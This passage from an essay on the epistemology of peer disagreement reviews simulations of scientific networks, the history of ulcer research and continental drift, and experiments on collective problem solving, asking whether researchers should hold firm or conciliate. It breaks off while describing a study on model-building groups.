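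Zollman first drew α and β at random from between 0 and 4. The methods had true success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, each researcher made 1,000 trials per round, and he checked after 10,000 rounds whether everyone had found the better method. The cycle again did best and the complete network worst. For groups of seven researchers, he then raised the upper limit on α and β, which allowed stronger starting beliefs. A limit of 1,000 changed little. At around 3,000, the three networks were about equally accurate. At limits such as 7,000, the ranking reversed and the complete network was by far the best.

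The complete network improved because its members no longer dropped a method after a few bad rounds. The cycle and the wheel got worse because their members saw too few results to overcome their starting beliefs, and many of these communities had still not agreed when the simulation stopped. Zollman concluded that a community with both stubborn members and limited sharing stays divided indefinitely. The simulations show only that the division can outlast 10,000 rounds, but by then each researcher has made ten million trials, so counting this as failure is reasonable.

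A research community needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. Either limited information sharing or stubbornness can provide it. He thought that research on stomach ulcers would have gone better with a little more of either, because one influential but mistaken study turned most of the field away from the right explanation.

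This supports premise 3 only for some communities. In a group like Ruth's, where everyone sees all the data at once, strong starting beliefs can prevent a hasty decision. In a field where researchers hear little about other laboratories' work, disagreement already lasts a long time, and more stubbornness could make it permanent.

### How hard the problem has to be

The difference between 0.5 and 0.501 is tiny, and Zollman reported that changing it did not alter the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when B's rate was 0.51 and disappeared when the rate reached 0.525. They never found the complete network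 doing better than the cycle, but over much of the range they found no difference.

When B's rate is 0.501, an average round has 501 successes and raises a researcher's credence from 0.52 to 0.522. When the rate is 0.525 and the researchers are trying to distinguish it from 0.475, an average round has 525 successes and raises her credence from 0.52 to 0.99, so bad luck has very little time to mislead anyone.

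Rosenstock and colleagues found that the network's structure matters most when the methods are nearly equal, the community is small and each researcher conducts few trials per round. In communities of 100 with Zollman's original rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in 100 percent. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the cycle took 1,977, about a hundred times as long.

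Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the success of large communities to the amount of data they produce. The starting credences seem to be at least as important. For 100 researchers, the limit of 1/(N − 1) is about 1 percent, close to the 0.88 percent of runs in which the complete network failed. Among 100 people with random credences, someone is almost bound to start out nearly certain that B is better, and that person will keep testing it through a run of bad results. So the ordinary spread of opinion may be enough to protect a large community, without anyone being unusually stubborn.

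Other simulations also suggest that errors are mostly confined to hard problems. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) compared learning among people whose contacts change over time with learning in fixed networks. People agreed on a wrong answer in only a few cases, all in the complete network and on the harder problems. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) modeled people who process information perfectly. Their group beliefs were still less accurate when they shared information without limits, especially if they mostly had contact with others like themselves. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now says that whether more connections are good or bad for a community's beliefs depends on what the community is trying to learn.

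Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should worry somewhat less about well-connected communities, since nobody knows how many real ones resemble the difficult cases. But the argument for holding firm concerns disagreement between peers. When equally able people who have read the same papers still disagree, the results so far have probably not made the answer obvious. Peer disagreement is therefore more common on problems where premature convergence is a danger.

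The size of the loss from a mistake also matters. If B succeeds 501 times in 1,000 and A succeeds 500 times, a community that wrongly settles on A loses one success in every thousand attempts, which hardly justifies years of delay. The mistake is more serious when one method is noticeably better but trials are so slow or expensive that researchers have little data. When Rosenstock and colleagues set B's rate at 0.51 and reduced the number of trials per round, the cycle's advantage grew. A vaccine trial that takes three years and enrolls a few hundred people is closer to these conditions.

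Rosenstock and colleagues still accept that communities need transient diversity, but they object to getting it by reducing communication, which would mean sharing less data in just those cases where data is scarce. They think it is better to have stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep investigating both theories even when one looks worse, because everyone can then see all the results. Researchers could also require more data before they accept or reject a theory.

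They describe a stubborn researcher by what she investigates, so their description would also fit Ruth if she conciliated and continued her trials anyway. Zollman's model can't represent a researcher like that.

### Other ways to keep both methods alive

Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared the effects of network density, community size, strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties (looser connections between otherwise separate groups). They found that reducing connections is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes far more resources. This is a problem for premise 3 as well as for Zollman's cycle. A community might have to accept the drawbacks of strong beliefs if nothing else prevented premature convergence. Because there are alternatives, a community that wants researchers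 to hold firm has to show that the extra accuracy is worth the extra trials, and that no method using fewer resources would do as well.

One compromise is to divide a field into groups that share everything internally but exchange results with other groups less often. In *Group problem solving* (2024), Jonard, Reijula and Marengo suggested that such semi-isolated groups could reconcile the need for variety with the need to spread good solutions. The Event Horizon Telescope project did something similar when it produced the first image of a black hole. Four teams worked on the data separately before comparing their images, so one team's mistake could not influence the others. Because all four were trying to make the same image, the separation protected the variety of their methods rather than a choice between rival theories.

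Weak ties may have a further advantage when the right answer changes. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023) modeled people who learn from one another while the best action changes. If the best action changes fast enough, a network with only strong links does little better than random choice in the long run, because everyone adopts the current best action and is slow to notice when it stops being the best. The best networks combined a large, closely connected group with smaller communities that made different choices and communicated with it through weak links. In Zollman's model, success rates never change, so communities lose nothing by giving up variety once they have the right answer. If a parasite can evolve resistance to a vaccine, it may be worth keeping a few people on the other method even after the field has agreed.

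Smaldino and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim about these mechanisms in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. They reviewed bandit models, landscape models, models of learning in companies, and several others, and argued that anything that prolongs transient diversity will improve the solution a group finally agrees on. The mechanisms they list include varied starting beliefs, varied ways of searching, sparse networks, infrequent contact, and even errors in copying other people's solutions. They also list "behavioral inertia", a reluctance to adopt someone else's solution unless it is substantially better than one's own.

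Of these mechanisms, behavioral inertia is the most like holding firm, though it is a reluctance to change what one does and need not involve any particular belief. If Smaldino and colleagues are right that all these mechanisms work the same way, a community that already has several of them gains less from adding stubborn members. The principle supports premise 1 more than premise 3, since it gives a reason to want variety but no special reason to get it from firm belief.

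Smaldino and colleagues say that the principle mostly fails when people can solve a problem by trial and error or when group members have conflicting interests, and that better solutions take longer to reach. The principle covers only the quality of the solution a group converges on, so it does not apply to communities that never agree, such as Zollman's stubborn researchers with few links. All the models they reviewed also assume that people agree about how good a solution is once they see it. In Ruth's case the dispute is partly about what the existing trial data show, so a promising new result from her might not convince her colleagues.

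Funders could preserve variety more directly by spending most of their money on the method that looks best and the rest on the alternative. The alternative could get a larger share when accuracy matters more than speed. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman see a role for funders because individual researchers have too little incentive to explore. Researchers who receive the smaller grants need not believe in their method, but they take a career risk because they are less likely to make a discovery. It seems fair to compensate them with longer grants or some other reward.

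This kind of coordination is difficult in a field with many separate funders, or where changing methods means buying new equipment and retraining staff. The experts who advise a funder may also disagree about which method is promising. The funder could avoid settling that disagreement by holding a lottery among proposals that pass a basic quality check, and could still give the favored method better odds.

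In medical research, funding may not fully replace sincere disagreement. Under a widely accepted ethical principle called equipoise, doctors should enroll patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If all ten researchers became confident that the protein vaccine was better, it could be unethical to give volunteers the whole-parasite vaccine just to keep the comparison going. Continued disagreement among informed researchers is one sign that the uncertainty is real. But Ruth's colleagues are at 0.3, and even if all ten researchers moved to 0.34, they would still be quite uncertain. Conciliation would threaten the trial only if it left the group much more confident than that.

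The bandit models so far do not show whether conciliation is harmful, because their researchers see one another's results but never their opinions. A researcher who starts at 0.9 does not learn that her colleagues started at 0.3, so she can neither move toward them nor hold firm against them. The complete network gives a reason to expect conciliation to do harm, because its protection comes from its most confident member. If everyone averaged their credences before the first trial, no one would be far more confident than the rest. Measuring how much this matters requires simulations in which researchers respond to one another's opinions as well as to the data.

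## Conciliatory and steadfast communities compared in simulations

In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven published a simulation in which researchers respond to one another's opinions as well as to data. Douven and Kelp (2011), in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*, describe how it works. A group of researchers wants to know some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of people that a vaccine protects. In each round, every researcher gets a noisy measurement of the true value and forms a new opinion:

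new opinion = α × (average opinion of her peers) + (1 − α) × (true value + random error).

A researcher's peers are everyone, including herself, whose opinion lies within a distance ε of hers. Douven's conciliatory researchers have ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. His steadfast researchers have ε = 0, so they ignore everyone else, and α = 0.5.

Steadfast groups got moderately close to the truth within a few rounds and then stopped improving. Conciliatory groups took longer but ended up much closer. Douven and Kelp report a similar trade-off in a model where researchers hold whole theories instead of single numbers. They conclude that there is no general answer to how peers should respond to disagreement, because it depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

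This seems to count against premise 2, because the researchers who moved toward one another's opinions were more accurate. But the comparison has several problems.

### Why Douven's conciliators were more accurate

Justin, Šešelja and colleagues point out in *The Mix Matters* that Douven's two groups differ both in how they respond to peers and in how much weight they give each new measurement, which is 50 percent for steadfast researchers and 10 percent for conciliatory ones. Douven's formula makes it possible to separate the effects of these two differences. An error in a researcher's starting opinion is multiplied by α in every round. New measurements keep adding errors, but for a steadfast researcher their combined effect settles at √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times the typical error of one measurement. The table gives the results for 25 researchers whose measurements are off by up to 0.2 in either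 direction.

| Response to peers | α | Rounds needed to halve a starting error | Typical error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast (Douven's version) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Conciliatory | 0.5 | 1 | about 0.06 |
| Steadfast | 0.9 | about 7 | 0.026 |
| Conciliatory (Douven's version) | 0.9 | about 7 | 0.012 |

α accounts for all of the difference in speed and most of the difference in accuracy. At the same α, averaging with peers makes researchers somewhat more accurate and no slower. Justin and colleagues got the same result when they reran the simulation with α fixed at 0.5 for everyone.

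Justin and colleagues also object that Douven's researchers have poor memories. A steadfast researcher who starts at 0.5 and then measures 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends at 0.7, although her four measurements average 0.6. When they let the researchers remember earlier measurements and gave the errors a bell-shaped distribution, the trade-off remained, but the conciliators' advantage in accuracy was smaller.

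Averaging estimates of a quantity also differs from what most conciliationists recommend. In Christensen's restaurant case, it would lead both friends to believe that they owe $44 each, which neither calculated, instead of dividing their confidence between $43 and $45. Averaging makes even less sense if researchers assess evidence by different methods, as Marxist and neoclassical economists do. De Langhe (2013), in *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems*, extended the model to such cases and found that splitting the difference was no longer the best strategy.

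The main problem for premise 2 is that everyone in Douven's model receives a new measurement every round, whatever they believe. Agreement never stops new evidence from coming in, so it can't be premature in Zollman's sense. Testing the premise requires a model in which researchers' opinions affect what they investigate.

### Three rules for belief and three for testing

Justin and colleagues built such a model by adding two steps to Zollman's bandit model. After the researchers have shared their data and updated on it, they also tell one another their estimates of each method's success rate, and then they respond to any disagreement. The researchers follow one of three rules for belief:

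- Steadfast researchers ignore other people's estimates. They still see everyone's data and learn from it.
- Averaging researchers replace their estimate for each method with the group's average. They remain as resistant to new data as they were before.
- Researchers who lower their resilience keep their estimates but treat them as resting on fewer trials. For example, if Ruth has 10,000 trials behind an estimate and each of nine colleagues differs from her by 0.01, she will treat it as resting on 9,100. New results then move her more easily.

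The last rule comes from the philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen. He had in mind cases where disagreement gives you reason to suspect a mistake but doesn't indicate which way to revise your view.

Justin and colleagues combined each of these with three rules for choosing what to test. Under the first, researchers always test the method they currently think is better, as in Zollman's model. Under the second, they do the same, except that in each round they have a 0.005 chance of testing the other method. Under the third, they switch methods only after the rival has looked better for a set number of rounds, usually 10.

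The groups had 3 to 12 members, all in contact with one another. The two methods succeeded at rates of 0.501 and 0.500, and each researcher made 1,000 trials per round for 10,000 rounds. Starting estimates were random, each as strong as if it were based on 2 to 500 trials. Justin and colleagues ran every combination 1,000 times and counted a run as successful only if all the researchers were testing the better method at the end.

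| Rule for choosing what to test | How conciliatory groups compared with steadfast ones |
|---|---|
| Always the current favorite | Significantly less accurate |
| The other method with probability 0.005 | Equally accurate |
| Switch after 10 rounds | Less accurate, though both kinds did better than when they always tested the favorite |
| Switch after 50 rounds (ten members) | Right in 93.1 percent of runs, against 95.7 percent for steadfast groups |

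Lowering resilience also did harm when researchers always tested their favorite. In that setting, averaging produced faster agreement but less accuracy, the reverse of Douven's trade-off.

### How averaging ends the tests

Suppose Ruth and two colleagues all correctly estimate that the protein method works 50 percent of the time. For the whole-parasite method, Ruth estimates 50.6 percent and her colleagues estimate 49.5 and 49.0 percent, while the true rate is 50.1 percent. If they are steadfast, Ruth keeps testing the whole-parasite method. Her colleagues see her results, which gradually bring all three estimates toward 50.1 percent, and they may eventually join her.

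If the three average their estimates for the whole-parasite method, they all arrive at 0.497 and work on the protein method. This estimate is too low, but nobody is collecting the data that would correct it. They will go back to the whole-parasite method only if a run of bad luck pushes their estimate for the protein method below 0.497.

Lowering resilience has the same result, but less directly. Ruth keeps her estimate of 0.506, but with so little resilience that one disappointing round can bring it below 0.5. Because everyone sees the same data and nobody resists it much, their estimates soon become nearly identical.

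Exploration prevents this because agreement no longer stops the tests. In a group of ten, a 0.005 chance of exploring means that someone tries the neglected method about once every 20 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds this gives about 500,000 trials, enough to reduce the typical error in the method's estimated success rate to about 0.0007. The real difference between the methods is 0.001, so a group that abandoned the better one early will probably notice its mistake. Most of the groups in the simulations still failed in some runs, which shows that the conciliators did not catch up merely because exploration had made the problem easy for everyone.

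A switching delay works in a similar way. If ten researchers are all using the better method when bad luck makes it look worse, a delay of 10 rounds gives them about 100,000 more trials before they switch, and a delay of 50 gives them about 500,000. By then, the bad luck will often have averaged out. The remaining gap of 2.6 percentage points at 50 rounds is only slightly larger than its margin of error. Justin and colleagues found that longer delays reduced it further.

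### What is left of premise 2

The argument for holding firm assumes that researchers mostly work on what they think most promising. In this model, that assumption is too weak, because conciliation did no harm even to researchers who tested their favorite method 99.5 percent of the time. Premise 2, that members who move toward one another's opinions end the division of labor too early, is therefore true only if those members also stop testing whatever they think is second best.

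Some philosophers have defended steadfastness by arguing that it leads scientists to uncover new evidence and examine old evidence more closely. Justin and colleagues reply that these are actions, which a researcher can take while suspending judgment about which theory is right.

The condition will hold in some fields and not in others. As Justin and colleagues note, an experimental physicist may need extremely expensive equipment to try a second approach, while a cognitive psychologist can often run another study cheaply. In medicine, the principle of equipoise can rule out further trials of the less favored treatment. Premise 2 is most plausible where exploring is expensive or forbidden.

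Even there, the simulations don't show that the harm is large. The two methods differ by one success in a thousand, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that Zollman's related results did not hold when the methods differed more. Justin and colleagues also tested only groups in which everyone is in contact with everyone else. In a sparse network, researchers would have fewer opinions to average, and different parts of the network might keep using different methods.

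The averaging rule also may not be a fair version of conciliation, since it averages estimates of success rates, much as Douven's does. Justin and colleagues answer that an estimate of 0.506 can also serve as a credence that the next trial will succeed, so researchers who average such estimates are splitting the difference between credences. This is a reasonable answer, but Ruth and her colleagues disagree about which method is better, and nobody in the model averages credences about that.

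### Other ways of choosing what to test

If a little exploration makes conciliation harmless, it matters whether researchers will do it. Kummerfeld and Zollman, who described this exploration rule in 2016, doubted that researchers left to themselves would explore enough. But Justin and colleagues' model requires very little exploration. If a researcher's favorite method really is better by 0.001, a round spent on the other method yields an average of one fewer success in 1,000 trials. At one such round in 200, she loses about 50 successes out of some five million over the whole simulation. In real research, the serious expense is setting up the second experiment, which the model leaves out.

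The delayed switching rule comes from Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja, who call it rational inertia. It fits ordinary research fairly well. A team with a three-year grant for a vaccine trial usually finishes the trial even if a rival method starts to look better in the second year. The team members can become less confident in their method while they continue to use it.

Researchers may also pick a method because others are neglecting it. Carlos Santana used a bandit model to study what he calls strategic disagreement. The researchers in his model learn which method their colleagues are testing, whereas those in the model by Justin and colleagues learn what their colleagues believe. Knowing what colleagues are testing is more useful to someone who wants to balance the community's effort across methods, as Kitcher's prize-seekers in effect did.

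Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, can have the same effect. In network models, a moderate amount of it often improves a group's learning, because the group considers more theories for longer before settling on one. A stronger bias can divide the group permanently. These results give only limited support to holding firm, because biased researchers mishandle data, while the steadfast researchers in Justin and colleagues' model update correctly on everybody's data and ignore only their colleagues' opinions.

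Conformity shows that firm belief does not always keep a method alive. In the model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, researchers like to do what their neighbors are doing. If a of a researcher's neighbors used method A in the last round and b of them used method B, she values A at

k(a − b) + her estimate of A's success rate,

and values B in the corresponding way, with b − a in place of a − b. The constant k measures how much she cares about fitting in. With k = 0.1, one extra neighbor on A is worth as much to her as a difference of 0.2 in success rates.

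In one set of simulations, groups of ten researchers chose between two methods with success rates of 0.5 and 0.55. When the strength of conformity, k, was 0.0005, the whole group ended up using the better method in 96 percent of runs. When k was 0.1, this fell to 55 percent. When k was 1, all the members used the same method in 99 percent of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16 percent. With more than two methods to choose from, groups with strong conformity did roughly as well as if they had picked at random.

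Nobody in this model conciliates, but researchers can be sure that the unpopular method is better and still not use it, so their colleagues never see the data that might persuade them. Premise 3 therefore also needs a condition, since members who hold firm preserve the division only if they act on their beliefs.

High conformity could improve results in one setting by slowing the group's agreement. In that setting, everyone was in contact, and researchers sometimes ignored social pressure and tried the method they privately preferred.

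A community has some choice about which of these mechanisms to encourage. Wu and O'Connor (2021) compare several of them in light of the ethical and practical constraints on real communities, and stress that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Funding a few exploratory trials has a clear advantage over relying on people's convictions, because a funder can stop paying for trials when the question is settled, but it is much harder to get people to give up a conviction at that point.

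### Sharing predictions and sharing verdicts

In the bandit models, a researcher's view of a method is a single estimate of how often it works. But two researchers can agree about what a scientific theory predicts while disagreeing about whether it is true. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modeled beliefs about a theory's predictions separately from beliefs about its truth. Each researcher in their model considers two theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen, and assigns each a probability and a set of estimates of the relevant quantities.

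In one experiment, eight researchers observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight others observed how its mass changed. The phlogiston and oxygen theories both predict gas uptake, but only the oxygen theory predicts the gain in mass that the second group saw. When the researchers shared only their estimates under each theory, the gas observers came to favor the phlogiston theory and the mass observers came to favor the oxygen theory. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor the oxygen theory.

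In another experiment, four researchers had full observations and twenty received only very weak evidence about gas and mass. The evidence supported phlogiston for the first 80 rounds and oxygen after that. When researchers shared their support for the theories, each moving her log-odds 2 percent of the way toward the group's average every round, the twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory. Without this sharing, they did not become nearly certain within the 600 rounds. When researchers shared only their estimates, the twenty changed theories even more slowly than with no sharing, although their predictions were modestly better.

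A researcher who moves their log-odds toward the group's average gradually conciliates about which theory is true, the question that the averaging rule in Justin and colleagues' model leaves out. Hallgren and colleagues' results show what a community can lose if its members ignore one another's verdicts. But the twenty were not peers of the four, who had much better evidence, and almost everyone agrees that people should defer to the better informed. Hallgren and colleagues note that their researchers do not choose experiments and that both theories always remain available. Agreement therefore can't stop anyone from collecting evidence, so the model leaves out the danger that premise 2 describes.

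Verdicts are also less useful when everyone judges by a misleading standard. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations in which 20 to 200 researchers collected data and built theories. Each theory was a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They compared how well the theories fitted the data already collected with how well they predicted the simulated world as a whole. Researchers consistently overrated their theories, especially in more complex worlds. Flexible theories were particularly deceptive because they could fit random noise in the data.

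The simulated researchers could copy parts of one another's theories. A stronger preference for copying from theories that looked successful correlated with better results for a community's worst theories (0.36) and poorer results for its best ones (−0.57). The average hardly changed. Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. The resulting communities ranked around the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

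A field that needs one excellent vaccine loses more when its best theories disappear than it gains when its worst ones improve. Like Wu's landscape model, this result supports developing a variety of theories, but it doesn't support steadfast belief. If all researchers overrate their own theories, Ruth has a reason to be less confident in hers, and her colleagues have the same reason to be less confident in the protein method. They could all lower their confidence and continue to develop both. Louis and Dubova's simulated researchers can't do this, because each holds only one theory at a time. Everyone in a community also follows the same copying strategy, so the simulations don't show how a mixture of strategies would do.

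### Why the models disagree

Conciliation improves accuracy in Douven's model, reduces it in one version of Justin and colleagues' model, and makes no difference in another. Assaad argues in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* that conflicts like this arise partly because modelers mean different things by communication. To compare these kinds of communication, he gave ten simulated researchers the same evidence about a true hypothesis for 100 rounds and let them share their data, average their credences, report only whether they believed the hypothesis, or say nothing.

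When researchers interpreted evidence correctly, sharing data worked best, followed by averaging and then silence. Assaad then gave each researcher a small random bias, so that some overvalued the hypothesis and others undervalued it. If the evidence was weak, averaging did best because the biases partly canceled out. Sharing data did worse than silence because a small bias can outweigh weak evidence. A result that should multiply the odds on the hypothesis by 1.04 instead multiplies them by 0.94 for the most negatively biased researcher, so more data takes her further from the truth.

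Groups that shared yes-or-no reports did badly throughout. A few early mistakes led some researchers to report that the hypothesis was false. Their neighbors treated each report as new evidence, then reinforced the mistake with reports of their own. Some groups became certain of the wrong answer even when the evidence was strong. If Ruth and her colleagues conciliate, they should therefore exchange credences and reasons instead of votes, and not count the same opinion again every time they hear it.

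Assaad's researchers, like Douven's, get new evidence in every round regardless of what they believe. This explains much of the conflict over conciliation. Averaging opinions cancels out individual errors, so it tends to help when evidence keeps arriving anyway, but it does harm when researchers who agree stop collecting the evidence that could show they are wrong. A small amount of exploration brings the second situation closer to the first.

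Assaad also warns that simulations of this kind show how an effect could arise, but not whether it does in real laboratories. Finding out whether conciliation has made actual communities abandon good ideas would take historical and experimental research into how their members chose what to work on.

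## Evidence from history and experiments

In his 2010 paper, Zollman supports his model with the history of research on stomach ulcers, now the standard real-life example of premature convergence. Two explanations of ulcers date from around 1875. In one, the stomach's own acid eats into its lining, and in the other, bacteria cause the damage.

### The ulcer story as Zollman tells it

Both explanations had some support in the early twentieth century. Researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals several times before 1900, and from 1915 antacids relieved patients' symptoms. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. He concluded that the earlier sightings came from contamination. According to Zollman, most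 researchers then abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

A few people still pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, gave his ulcer patients antibiotics from 1958 onward, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren, using a silver stain, saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. Most of the field did not believe him or his colleague Barry Marshall. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers then replicated their work, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

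Zollman does not blame the researchers who gave up on bacteria, since they had one large, careful study against the idea and only a few scattered reports for it. The acid explanation also looked good in practice. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, when Marshall and Warren proposed their hypothesis, acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo, although the ulcers tended to return when treatment stopped. Zollman thinks the problem was that Palmer's study convinced almost everyone. In his model, this corresponds to one round of bad results pushing a complete network below the point at which anyone would test the better method.

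### Had the field already moved on?

Palmer can only have turned researchers away from the bacterial hypothesis if some of them were working on it in 1953. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether any were in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, then searched the full text of 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" or a variant appeared in 145.

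They also ran a broader search covering the years after Palmer's study. Of 2,579 PubMed entries on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, ten contained a word beginning with "bacter". Of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964, thirteen did. The share was about 0.4 percent in both periods, with no sign of a collapse in 1954. Most of the ten earlier papers were about other topics, such as infections after an ulcer had burst, so there was very little research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers for Palmer's study to stop.

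Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the earlier decline. Researchers who thought bacteria caused ulcers had blamed the wrong ones. Edward Rosenow, for instance, thought streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing the infected parts. Others could not replicate his results, and the theory was discredited by 1940. A few years later, surgeons began treating ulcers fairly successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which drew attention to stress. By then, many doctors thought ulcers had several causes, so they were not choosing between two rival methods as the researchers in a bandit model do.

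The study has important gaps. Most of the papers it counted came from the United States, and researchers writing in other languages may have taken bacteria more seriously. Citation records for the period were too sparse to show how many scientists relied on Palmer, so he may still have discouraged a revival of interest in bacteria. But a count of what people published at the time is better evidence than what Warren, Marshall and other ulcer researchers wrote decades later, which is the main basis for the usual story.

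Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the bacterial hypothesis still deserved work in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study. Freedberg and Barron had warned in 1940 that ordinary stains could miss these bacteria, and Palmer cited their paper. The information needed to challenge his result was therefore in print. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that researchers shared too little information, whereas Zollman thought they had shared too much.

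If both studies are right, the ulcer case supports premise 1 of the argument for holding firm, since patients would probably have benefited if more people had kept working on bacteria. It gives premise 2 much less support. Supporters of the bacterial theory seem to have lost ground because their experiments failed and other treatments worked, and there is no evidence that they gave up out of deference to their peers. The evidence for premise 3 is also mixed. Lykoudis held firm for years but had little effect on other researchers, who never saw his data. Marshall's persistence did matter, but he had new results that his critics had not yet replicated. He was therefore better informed than they were, and even a conciliationist could have told him to keep his view.

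Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a better example, which would have to be a community that first worked on the superior theory and then dropped it because misleading results spread too widely. They point out that when evidence seems to count against a good theory, scientists usually split into camps and argue. If so, real communities already have much of the variety that firm believers are supposed to provide.

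### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, especially in the United States. The field accepted it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming along undersea ridges. Radomski and colleagues include continental drift among the few well-known theories that scientists abandoned or ignored too early, but they don't think the rapid spread of misleading results explains its early rejection.

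During those decades, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit was one of the theory's most persistent defenders. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington funded his trip to South America to compare its rocks with those he knew at home. In 1927 he published the many similarities he had found, and he defended drift at length in *Our Wandering Continents* (1937). He died in 1948, long before most of his colleagues agreed with him.

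Du Toit illustrates premise 3, because his conviction led him to collect evidence that his opponents had little reason to look for. It is less clear that the theory needed people like him to survive. Much of the decisive evidence came from ocean surveys done for other purposes, and some came from people who had doubted drift. The British geophysicist Keith Runcorn, who studied the ancient magnetism preserved in rocks, at first thought his data could be explained without moving continents. He changed his mind in the mid-1950s, when measurements from Europe and North America fit together only if the two had drifted apart.

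Du Toit is also easy to admire because he turned out to be right. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued against continental drift in the 1920s and still rejected it when he died in 1989, about twenty years after most of his field had accepted it. He held firm at least as long as du Toit. We can't learn much from famous cases about how often scientists who hold firm turn out to be right, because people remember the vindicated ones much better than the ones who were wrong.

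### Experiments on who can see whose results

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in advance and can randomly assign people to different kinds of groups. Most experiments on collective search vary how many of the other members' results each person can see, so they test the effects of limited contact and provide little direct evidence about firm belief.

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers over several rounds. Each guess earned a score, and people could see the guesses and scores of their neighbors in a network. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different guess would have scored just as well. In two others, networks made up of local clusters did better on problems that required a broad search, while networks with more long-distance links did better on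 problems that required less exploration. This is roughly what one would expect from Zollman's model.

Four years later, a larger study found the opposite. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 players searched a two-dimensional map for the most valuable spot. The map was designed with the features that were supposed to favor slow communication. Of the eight networks tested, those that spread information quickly did better. Players also did better in groups than alone, because good solutions could spread.

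One possible reason is that all eight networks gave each player only three neighbors, so even the fastest was far from a complete network and may already have been sparse enough to avoid premature convergence. Another is that players could move to any point on the map at any time. If a group settled on a mediocre spot, one lucky guess elsewhere could still lead it to a better one.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a task where this kind of escape was much harder. Students worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. In each of 72 trials, each student combined three ingredients and learned how well the mixture worked. Some mixtures yielded a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. The new ingredients came from two separate lines of discovery, A and B, each with three stages. The best remedies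 required the third ingredient from each line, A3 and B3.

In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after every trial. The partially connected groups were split into three pairs. Members saw only their partner's remedies at first, but from the 36th trial onward people occasionally visited another pair. The 144 students (a figure from Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*) formed twelve groups of each kind.

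| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on. But when somebody found a useful new ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two trials, and the whole group then pursued the same line of remedies. Starting again on the other line would have meant accepting worse remedies for a while. These groups typically stopped improving about halfway through. In the partially connected groups, different pairs often pursued different lines and later combined what they had found.

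Derex and Boyd's experiment is strong evidence that too much contact can be harmful, but the size of the effect depends on the task. They designed the problem so that no group could reach the best remedies without exploring both lines. They also point out that copying was very easy. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can lose skills and may take much longer to learn of a useful discovery.

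Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a problem closer to real research. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and asked them to build models that predicted things such as a large company's weekly sales. Participants chose which of 14 variables to include, so there were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could either change one variable in their own model or copy someone else's.

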